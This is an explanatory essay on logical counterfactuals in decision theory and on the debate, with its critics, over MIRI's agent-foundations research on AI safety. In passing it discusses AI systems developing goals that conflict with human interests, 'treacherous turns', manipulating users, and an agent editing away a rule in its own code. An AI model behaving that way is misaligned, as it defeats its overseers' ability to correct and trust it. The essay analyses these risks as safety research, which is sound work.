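# Why logical counterfactuals were thought to matter for AI alignment, and the skeptics

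## What would happen if a fixed program chose differently

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a deterministic program produced an output that it provably does not produce. Most counterfactuals describe something that could have happened, such as "If it had rained, the match would have stopped." But a deterministic program has exactly one output for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles.

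The question entered AI research largely through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from doing harm. In 2014 its researchers listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem because they believed leaving it unsolved endangered AI safety.

The problem comes from decision theory, the formal account of which available option is best, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. The basic method is to list the available actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and pick the action with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, located the difficulty in the second step when both the agent and its environment are deterministic, as with a program running in a simulated world. The agent's code rules out every action but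 one, yet the agent has to evaluate the others too, because it chooses by comparing them. Wei Dai had already posed the puzzle in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which an AI that can read its own source code S must choose an output, and "run S" does not explain how it should choose.

A programmer outside the world can test a different choice more easily, by replacing the agent with another program and running the world again. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that this works only because someone has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Making that separation is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the world has to do it without help.

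### Treating the action as news

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the outcome expected on learning that the agent took it. The calculation uses ordinary conditional probability:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If an agent can tell from its own code that it will not take some action, it gives that action probability zero. EDT's formula for that action then becomes 0/0, which is undefined. EDT therefore cannot evaluate the actions that the agent needs to compare with the one it will take.

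An obvious repair is to make the agent uncertain about which action it will take. Real hardware sometimes fails, so every action has at least a small probability, and EDT can divide by it. In reply, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that almost always takes a worse action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. On learning that it had taken the best action, this agent would conclude that radiation had damaged it and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best action is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5, and the reset costs 8. EDT then scores the best action at 2 and recommends the worse one. The correlation between damage and the best action is real, but it reflects what would cause the agent to take that action, and the agent wanted to know the action's effects.

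Demski and Garrabrant consider a stronger repair, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random, at times it cannot predict. It can then learn from experience what each action leads to. This helps in many cases, but it goes wrong when someone else can predict the agent. In their example, someone applying to be a security guard is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might be profitable because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled disposition to steal. The random theft therefore doesn't teach the agent what would happen if it were disposed to steal.

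### Playing against an exact copy

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it causes, holding everything causally separate from it fixed. In the standard formal version, one draws the world as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects and the agent's action as a single node. One then cuts the arrows that lead into that node, sets the node to the action under consideration and follows the consequences forward. The method never divides by zero, and it deals with the cosmic rays, because the cut removes the arrow from the radiation to the action. (Where to put the action node is a fair question when the agent is really a mass of transistors, perhaps spread over several machines. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a gap in CDT as well.)

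CDT runs into trouble when two copies of one deterministic program play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither copy can physically affect the other, so an agent following CDT assigns some probability p to the other's cooperation and holds p fixed while comparing its own actions. Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p), or 2p. Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

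But the two outputs must match, so the outcomes that pay 0 and 3 can't occur. The mistake, if it is one, is holding p fixed as the agent's choice changes. Since p is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, the same two formulas give 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating also does better against some inexact copies. If the opponent matches the agent's choice 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2.

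Many decision theorists still accept defection here, because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of them, takes that side in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later MIRI theory of the same family. He calls the advice to cooperate "insane", though he grants that in a parallel case about blackmail neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He would instead get cooperation by building agents that care what happens to others. That works in the game above. An agent that adds its copy's payoff to its own gets 4 from cooperating if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, compared with 3 and 2 from defecting. This is a sensible answer for an engineer who wants cooperative machines, but it is less help to Soares and Fallenstein, who wanted a definition of the best action for any given preferences, including selfish ones.

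### Changing the output everywhere at once

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal, picks the best overall policy by considering what follows if its algorithm outputs each one. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does on each possible observation. In the copy game there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just "cooperate" or "defect". Supposing a different choice in UDT changes the algorithm's output, and with it the behaviour of every machine that runs the algorithm, whereas in CDT it changes only what one machine does. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it outputs "defect", the agent gets 1, so a purely selfish agent cooperates.

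This is a logical counterfactual, and we need a way to evaluate it. One idea is to extend the causal graph with a node for the algorithm itself and arrows from that node to both players' actions. But nobody knew how to draw such a graph from a physical description of the world. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, mirror the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, or act on a rough and partly wrong model of the agent. A theory of logical counterfactuals needed to explain how far a change in the agent's output should spread in each of these cases.

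The other idea was to let mathematical proof do the spreading. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, write A() for the agent's output and E() for the outcome that the environment computes, where the environment is itself a program with the agent inside it. Proofs come from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to express facts about what programs output. The procedure runs as follows:

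1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
2. Go through the actions in order. For each action a, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then E() = o", where o is the current outcome.
3. Return the first action for which such a proof exists.
4. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the actions again. If the outcomes run out, return the first action on the list.

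In the copy game, the possible outcomes for the agent are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search begins with 3. Cooperating would yield 2 and defecting would yield 1, so there is no proof that either yields 3. The search moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and returns "cooperate". The procedure needs no separate information about where the copy is, because any proof about the outcome already takes the copy into account. It does need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists, so no computer could run it. Soares and Fallenstein thought this acceptable in a definition of the best choice, since a definition doesn't have to be run.

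### A program that always outputs Low

The proof search breaks down in a much simpler case, where the environment yields 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the agent is a one-line program that always outputs Low. High is plainly the best available action, but the proof search can't be relied on to find it.

Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program does not output Med. In formal logic a contradiction implies everything, so once A() ≠ Med is a theorem, "if A() = Med, then E() = 3" is a theorem too, as is the same statement with 2 or any other value in place of 3. The search starts with the outcome 3. If Med comes before High in its list of actions, the search finds the vacuous proof that Med leads to 3 and returns Med. If High comes first, it returns High, so whether the answer is right depends on the order in which the actions are listed.

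People seem to handle such suppositions better than formal logic does. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It makes sense to say that if P = NP, the internet's cryptography would fail, and it would still make sense after a proof that P ≠ NP. Formal logic gives no reason to prefer that statement to "if P = NP, the internet's cryptography would be fine". Schwarz raises the same problem and adds that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of the axioms of arithmetic has beliefs that violate the laws of probability, since those axioms imply that the supposition is false.

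The search does better when the agent under study is the search procedure itself, working from a description of its own code. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the search would not return some action a. It would then also prove, by the same empty reasoning as before, that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The search would find that proof in its first pass and return either a or another action it had reached sooner. It cannot return a, because Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false. If it returns another action, the agent actually takes that action, so the best outcome follows. If Peano arithmetic instead cannot rule out any action in advance, there are no empty proofs to find. Either way, the agent gets the best outcome that it can prove attainable.

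This rescue depends on the order of the search. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied simple agents that know the order in which they look for proofs, and showed that only starting from the highest possible outcome guarantees the best result. This has much the same effect as Vladimir Nesov's rule of "playing chicken with the universe", under which the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, takes that action at once. A sound proof system can therefore contain no such proof. Benson-Tilsen was not wholly satisfied with this approach, since the agent reasons well only by undermining its knowledge of itself, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

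The self-referential trick doesn't help with the always-Low program either. Soares and Fallenstein wondered what it means to ask what would happen if that program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

An agent with a slightly different decision rule can choose badly because of what it proves about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields some amount x and taking the $10 yields some amount y, with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If a proof of this exists, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second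 half counts as true because the agent does not take the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5, so more thinking doesn't help. Doubt about the situation often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can run the same argument within the 95%.

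### Whether an answer exists

Proof-based UDT has limits besides spurious proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, foresees the 9 and writes 1, so being the better predictor loses it money.

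Randomness causes a deeper problem. In a world with randomness, there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome, so the agent has to work out an expected value given that A() = a. For a deterministic agent, every action but one again has probability zero, the same problem that made EDT fail. A theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to work out, might help. An agent with this kind of uncertainty could know its own code without yet knowing its output. No satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed when Soares and Fallenstein wrote, though they were optimistic that more research would bring significant progress. But they could not say which laws of logic fail when a program outputs something other than what it actually outputs, or how that failure affects other programs. They wrote,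 "It is not clear that these questions are meaningful," and it was also unclear to them whether any satisfactory method of reasoning about logical counterfactuals exists.

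## MIRI's case that the gap was a safety risk, 2014 to 2018

Soares and Fallenstein worked on a question that might turn out to be meaningless because they did not believe that testing could show a smarter-than-human AI to be safe. They point to a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned circuit-board tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its designers could find many more options that they never thought of and so could not write tests for.

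MIRI's researchers wanted a formal understanding of why a system should work. This requires an exact statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone has a system to explain, but researchers can start on the statement straight away. For a system that makes decisions, the statement is a definition of the best available action. That definition depends on counterfactuals, which is how logical counterfactuals came to be on a list of safety problems.

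Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the ideal to understand what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought that without a comparable ideal for decisions in general, anyone judging a practical AI would have to rely on intuition.

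The chess analogy supports only half of what Soares and Fallenstein needed. Chess programmers also learned which shortcuts worked by playing many games, and the safety argument starts from the claim that such practice won't be enough for a superintelligence. With a definition of the best action, designers would know what a system should do, but not that it would keep doing it in a situation nobody foresaw. That assurance has to come from the explanation that Soares and Fallenstein put off.

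One might expect AI researchers to fill the gap anyway, since a machine that decides badly is not much use. Soares and Fallenstein replied that CDT, for all its faults, might be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. Developers would then have no pressing need for anything better, and an AI that shared human goals could still act badly because of how it reasoned about its options. (They accepted that decision theory can sound more like general AI theory than safety research, and that progress on it might make AI of every kind easier to build. They thought it would help the builders of aligned systems most.)

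### Leaving the repair to the AI

Soares and Fallenstein argued that even an AI smart enough to be dangerous might not notice and fix a decision theory that loses money, because it would use that same theory to judge whether a change was an improvement. They were happy to leave much other research to machines. An automated engineer with poor eyesight, for example, could still do good work on computer vision, and would have a reason to.

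An agent following CDT will fix some of its own faults. Suppose someone is about to copy it and have it play the copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma described above. If the agent rewrites itself now so that it will cooperate, the copy inherits the change. This is an ordinary causal effect, so CDT recommends the rewrite. But if the agent misses this chance, and it and its copy can each rewrite themselves just before the game, neither rewrite can affect the other player. CDT then recommends leaving the code alone, and both defect.

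The agent wants the same thing on both occasions, but its actions can cause less on the second. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of forming counterfactuals its *optimization target*. Preferences rank the outcomes and counterfactuals link each action to an outcome, so an agent needs both to have a best action. A CDT agent's target drifts over time, because the agent can no longer causally influence some things that it once could. A CDT agent that foresees this will rewrite itself to stop the drift, but it will keep the target it has when it does so. It will then do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but as badly as before in problems that began earlier.

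The retro blackmail problem describes how a blackmailer could exploit the remaining weakness. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code and can reliably predict what an agent running it will do. The researcher also has a virus that, if released, will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before they decide whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

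Committing to refuse looks like the obvious move, since the researcher won't release the virus against an AI that will not pay. But the prediction comes from studying the original code, which amounts to watching a second instance of the AI face the same choice. In millions of dollars, the AI's results are:

| | Predicted instance commits | Predicted instance does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI commits to refusing** | 0 | −150 |
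| **AI does not commit** | 0 | −100 |

The AI's rewrite has no causal effect on the instance that the researcher studies, so CDT treats the column as fixed. Committing gains nothing in the left column and costs an extra $50 million in the right, so the AI doesn't commit. The predicted instance doesn't either, so the researcher foresees payment and releases the virus, and the AI loses $100 million. But both instances start from the same code and face the same choice, so only the top-left and bottom-right results can occur, and the AI would have lost nothing by committing. If the AI were sure the other instance would not commit, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from adding the commitment to its code.

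Proof-based UDT avoids the loss, at least in a simpler version of the problem where the AI cannot rewrite itself. Its proof search finds a proof that refusing leads to a loss of zero, the best possible outcome, and returns "refuse".

The example also works with imperfect prediction. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability q and releases the virus whenever they predict that the AI will pay. An AI that would pay loses 100q on average, and one that would refuse loses 150(1 − q), so refusing is the better policy whenever q is above 0.6. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that less exotic cases could arise between an AI and its programmers, who know how it works and might predict its choices 90% of the time.

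Retro blackmail is good evidence that more intelligence need not remove the flaw. The agent is making no mistake by its own standard, so thinking harder gives it no reason to change. Retro blackmail is weaker evidence that the flaw is dangerous, because the AI loses money to a blackmailer who has its source code, and Soares and Fallenstein do not explain how that would lead to harm on the scale they feared. A designer who thought of retro blackmail could also write the refusal into the original code, where the blackmailer would find it, but that would not fix the unforeseen cases that worried Soares and Fallenstein.

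Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if nobody managed to formalize logical counterfactuals before powerful AI arrived. The AI might work out which decision theory humans would have wanted if they'd had more time to think, an approach they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People would still have to trust the AI to make that one decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it unclear whether existing decision theory was good enough even for that. If people settled for CDT as a stopgap, someone would still have to specify which options the agent has and what counts as an observation. So they recommended more work on decision theory whether or not logical counterfactuals make sense. But the fallback requires much less of the theory, and they only doubted that existing theory was good enough for that one decision; they didn't show that it wasn't.

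### Reasoning that nobody designed

Soares and Fallenstein mostly wrote as if designers would choose an AI's decision procedure. In machine learning, designers choose a training method and often cannot tell how the resulting system reasons. When MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares, its executive director, said that he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct, principled understanding of how it did its abstract reasoning. Soares thought this disagreement was a central reason they worked on different projects.

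A few months later Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's newer research programme on machine learning, wrote up what MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called the "key motivations" for highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD was MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that covered decision theory, logical uncertainty, world-models and reasoning about smarter agents.

Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and which the designers by default do not understand. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, the designers understood the tree search, the self-play and the training method. Whatever the trained network does internally to suggest moves is subsystem reasoning. Taylor was mainly interested in where a system does its consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions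 by predicting what they lead to, as people do when they carry out plans over months or years. She put MIRI's main concern in five steps, using MIRI's term "pivotal act" for an act that would decisively change humanity's prospects:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. The usual way of developing AI will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
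3. So if development takes its usual course, those first systems will do this reasoning in subsystems.
4. A subsystem that reasons this way will probably come with a more or less arbitrary goal, which conflicts with human interests.
5. So the usual course of development will produce powerful systems with the wrong goals, and catastrophe will follow.

An AI that did all its planning at the top level would still need the right goal, so Taylor did not present HRAD as a complete solution to alignment.

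Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the write-up, agreed that the third step follows from the first two, but he was sceptical of the first. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but not about consequences in the physical world, and he thought the first systems capable of pivotal acts might likewise reason well only within certain domains. He was also torn about the fourth step, because the process that selects a subsystem might push its goal toward something reasonable. The reply was that agents with very different final goals pursue similar things along the way, so selecting for useful behaviour does little to determine the goal. Taylor herself questioned the second step, because AlphaGo's tree search already dealt with part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a full theory, and engineers might continue to get by on that kind of practical understanding.

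Soares corrected Taylor on a different point. She had attributed to MIRI the intuition that good reasoning has a small core, which theorists can discover and which matters a great deal for what AI can do. Soares said he would worry noticeably less if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI. They would then have the understanding by the time they needed it. He expected that they could build one without that understanding, and that the result would be much harder to align. People who understood the core would be better able to design systems whose planning happened in parts they could inspect.

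Another commenter agreed that learned subsystems would become smarter than the top level but doubted that they would contain any simple core, expecting instead a pile of hacks with no short, complete description. If that is right, a theory of ideal decisions may be little help in understanding the AI that a company actually trains. Soares's version of the argument survives this objection because it does not depend on every capable system having such a core. But it does require someone to build an AI by the transparent route, and that AI must be good enough for people to use instead of an opaque one. Neither he nor Taylor showed in this exchange how that would happen.

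The weakest point in MIRI's case that logical counterfactuals mattered to AI safety was that the five steps would justify any research that made an AI's planning easier to understand. Taylor conceded that nobody had yet argued cleanly for studying decision theory in particular rather than, for example, how to train agents that plan using a learned model of the world. She thought the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

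### Clearing up a muddled concept

MIRI came to describe this kind of work as deconfusion, meaning research that makes a muddled concept clear enough to think about, whether or not it yields an algorithm. In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Rob Bensinger explained that MIRI's researchers studied counterfactuals because the best existing account of good reasoning failed to handle them, which suggested that the account was missing something important. He said MIRI was not trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Demski and Garrabrant likewise separate the engineering problem of building a learning agent from the problem of working out what building one means.

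Bensinger compared the situation to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Trial and error might produce such a machine, as evolution produced humans without understanding anything. But the builders would be "flying blind", with little ability to predict how a design would behave or trace a fault to its cause.

He also quoted a formulation by Soares that states more precisely why counterfactuals are needed. Let f be the function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the world is if the AI takes it. The whole problem of AI is then to find an action that makes f large. Decision theory has to settle which function f is, because "if the AI takes it" can mean different things. In the copy game, f is larger for defecting under CDT and for cooperating under UDT. A better optimizer will not correct the choice of f, because it is only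 better at maximizing the f it has. This makes the relevance of logical counterfactuals much clearer when designers specify f, but they may never write down such a function for a system that learns its own way of choosing actions.

Some of MIRI's researchers expected little of the mathematics to reach a real AI. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that the techniques in a safe AI would have very simple cores and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over. It also quotes Abram Demski, who did not think there was one true decision theory. Demski worked on agent foundations, MIRI's name for its whole theoretical programme, because he was still confused about agency and thought safety work looked fairly hopeless while the confusion lasted.

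Deconfusion is hard to test in advance. Bensinger's other analogy was the theory of gravity, which makes it vastly easier to design a rocket, but gravity and probability are both cases where people found a theory and it proved useful. By 2016 MIRI had one result of its own, logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computation. It was a real advance on logical uncertainty, and in some models, agents that used it learned sane beliefs about their own actions. But Soares told the people questioning MIRI that logical induction was one step on a path, not a tool for aligning AI systems, and not terribly useful in isolation.

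### Four different claims

Rice and Manheim found that people had made four distinct arguments for HRAD, sometimes without making clear which one they meant. The first two columns below follow their definitions, and the third gives the kind of evidence each argument would need.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidental utility** | HRAD research produces some value for safety, though other research may produce more. | A safety problem that the research helped someone understand |
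| **Deconfusion** | Nobody can align advanced AI while concepts such as agency and counterfactuals remain so muddled. Clearing them up helps even without a precise theory. | A clearer concept that improved how someone designed or checked an AI |
| **Precise specification** | Alignment requires a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, and such a theory is possible. | The theory, and a capable AI that someone built from it |
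| **Prediction** | Alignment requires a theory exact enough to predict how any agent will behave, and such a theory is possible. | Correct predictions about AI systems whose designers did not use the theory |

Rice and Manheim distinguish precise specification from prediction using a predicate P(x), which means that people can understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced system, which designers may build to suit the theory. Prediction requires P(x) to be true of every x, including learned systems whose internal workings nobody understands.

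The people involved combined these views in different ways. Wei Dai defended decision theory research on the modest ground that it helps people understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI unsafe. But he also worried that it might do net harm by advancing AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but he was not necessarily working toward that himself. Rice and Manheim knew of no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, did make it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but allows predictions that nobody could work out in practice from the lower-level laws.

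Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 argument falls somewhere between deconfusion and precise specification, since they wanted an exact definition of the best action but did not expect anyone to run it. Their proof search fails on a program that always outputs Low. That failure is progress if the goal is deconfusion, because it exposes a muddle in the idea of what a program could have chosen, but if the goal is precise specification, it only shows that the theory is unfinished.

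Prediction also requires real AI systems to resemble the agents in the theory. A common argument for this is that a sophisticated AI would probably not let others exploit it, and so would probably maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023) that this inference fails. Bales also suggests that a formal model of an advanced AI's decision procedure is, at least sometimes, not what matters most.

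Every argument except incidental utility also depends on how HRAD compares with safety research based on machine learning. In Rice and Manheim's analysis, HRAD deserves priority only if AI safety matters, safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the deconfusion, precise specification and prediction arguments is right. No theorem about counterfactuals can establish the second condition, which depends on how well the machine learning research turns out.

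## Outside reviews, Dewey's critique and the machine-learning doubts, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy organised a review of MIRI's research to help decide how much money to give it. Open Philanthropy had found the research unusually hard to judge because it fitted no single academic field and few people had the right background. MIRI submitted five recent results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by its newer staff. Four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the first four results, with two advisors reading each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours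 trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covered five results, none of them on counterfactuals. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned reflective reasoning, which is how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Counterfactuals came up only in passing, through their connection to logical uncertainty. One advisor thought that progress on counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty but not the reverse. Soares disagreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He saw logical uncertainty as a prerequisite for sound counterfactual reasoning, because an agent in the copy game has to assign a probability to an output that its own code rules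 out.

Soares had told Open Philanthropy in advance that, for three of the four papers, he thought the outside reviewers' most likely verdict would be "meh."

| Paper | Subject | Soares's chance of a "good" verdict | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A theorem prover that reasons about its own kind of proof | 10% | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could have started the project |
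| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when answers arrive late | 8% | Little new; one reviewer thought a competent graduate student could get the main results in "a day or two" |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Approximating answers that take too long to compute | 25% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisors' as well |

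Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected a cool reception whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress, but a funder then has little evidence except MIRI's own opinion. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but argued that the two weaker papers had led directly to logical induction.

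Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave as much as it did partly because it doubted its own verdict and partly to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also noted that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

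Wei Dai later objected that all four advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment, so they might share a blind spot. One reply was that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. This reply addresses whether the advisors understood MIRI's work more than whether they shared a blind spot.

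### What Dewey accepted and what he doubted

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent over 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD, and that he had settled for a simpler case than Taylor's five steps. The simpler case was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that for many systems there will be a point after which people can't intervene. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so the work has to start with that description. Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

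Dewey accepted much of the case for HRAD. He agreed that CDT was an unsatisfying account of how an AI should decide, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of how it worked that made them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide one.

His first reason was that he had found no case in which anyone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The closest examples were AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction AIXI relies on. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

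Soares replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the precedents of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and pointed out that Bayesian justifications are useful in modern machine learning. Each of these three developed a theory of one aspect of computation or reasoning, whereas Dewey had asked about descriptions of whole systems. A theory of logical counterfactuals would also cover only one aspect, so Soares chose the better comparison for this topic. Another commenter suggested temporal logic, which engineers use to state exactly how programs that share data should behave ("a process that asks for access will eventually get it"). It leaves most of a program's design open but still helps prevent a notoriously difficult class of bugs.

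Dewey also worried that HRAD's idealized results would be hard to apply to working systems. Engineers would have to approximate them, and the approximations might need too much computation or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. HRAD's concepts might also fit real systems poorly. It may be possible to call a neural network that predicts its next input an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail. Dewey suggested testing HRAD by using it to diagnose problems in existing AI systems. For instance, a theory of logical uncertainty might reveal ways AlphaGo's tree search could fail. He thought successes of this kind were most likely to change his mind.

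Dewey also counted HRAD's shortage of supporters against it. He expected promising basic science to win over more AI researchers, including some who already cared about alignment, and other topics that MIRI had proposed did attract them. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia explained the difference. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up. He blamed poor communication and social dynamics for that, because the handful of philosophers he knew to have evaluated the work seriously had persuaded him that it was good. HRAD had no comparable group of AI researchers behind it. Dewey also relied on the absence of good objections to the decision theory, but Schwarz had not yet published his. He praised the theory as philosophy, which leaves open whether anyone building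 an AI would need it.

### Learning to reason from people

Dewey's strongest reservation was that he saw a better option, drawn from Christiano's work, which was to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could then make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could use any decision theory people know how to formalize, along with the rules of thumb and sanity checks that let people cope without knowing which decision theory is correct. It could also consult humans when it was unsure. If this worked, designers would not need to solve logical counterfactuals first.

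Dewey believed that rough success would be enough. As Christiano had argued, an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed, and an AI that starts out roughly right will ask for guidance rather than manipulate its users. If researchers did need something like HRAD, Dewey expected some earlier, weaker systems to fail in ways that revealed this. He conceded that some failures would not show up early, particularly "treacherous turns", which appear only once a system is very capable.

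Dai thought it too early to call this approach more promising, since it had received at least ten times less online discussion than MIRI's and its problems might not have come to light. One problem he raised was that if human overseers reject a powerful but dangerous technique, their AI still has to compete with AIs whose makers allow it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, with some written as pseudocode and code, and that MIRI would also face many of the same difficulties. Solomonoff induction and logical induction, for example, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He took this as a reason to work on the shared difficulties before problems such as decision theory. Dai was right that the alternative was untested, but Christiano's answer gave even someone who rejected his approach a reason to question the priority of logical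 counterfactuals.

### How Dewey's four figures fit together

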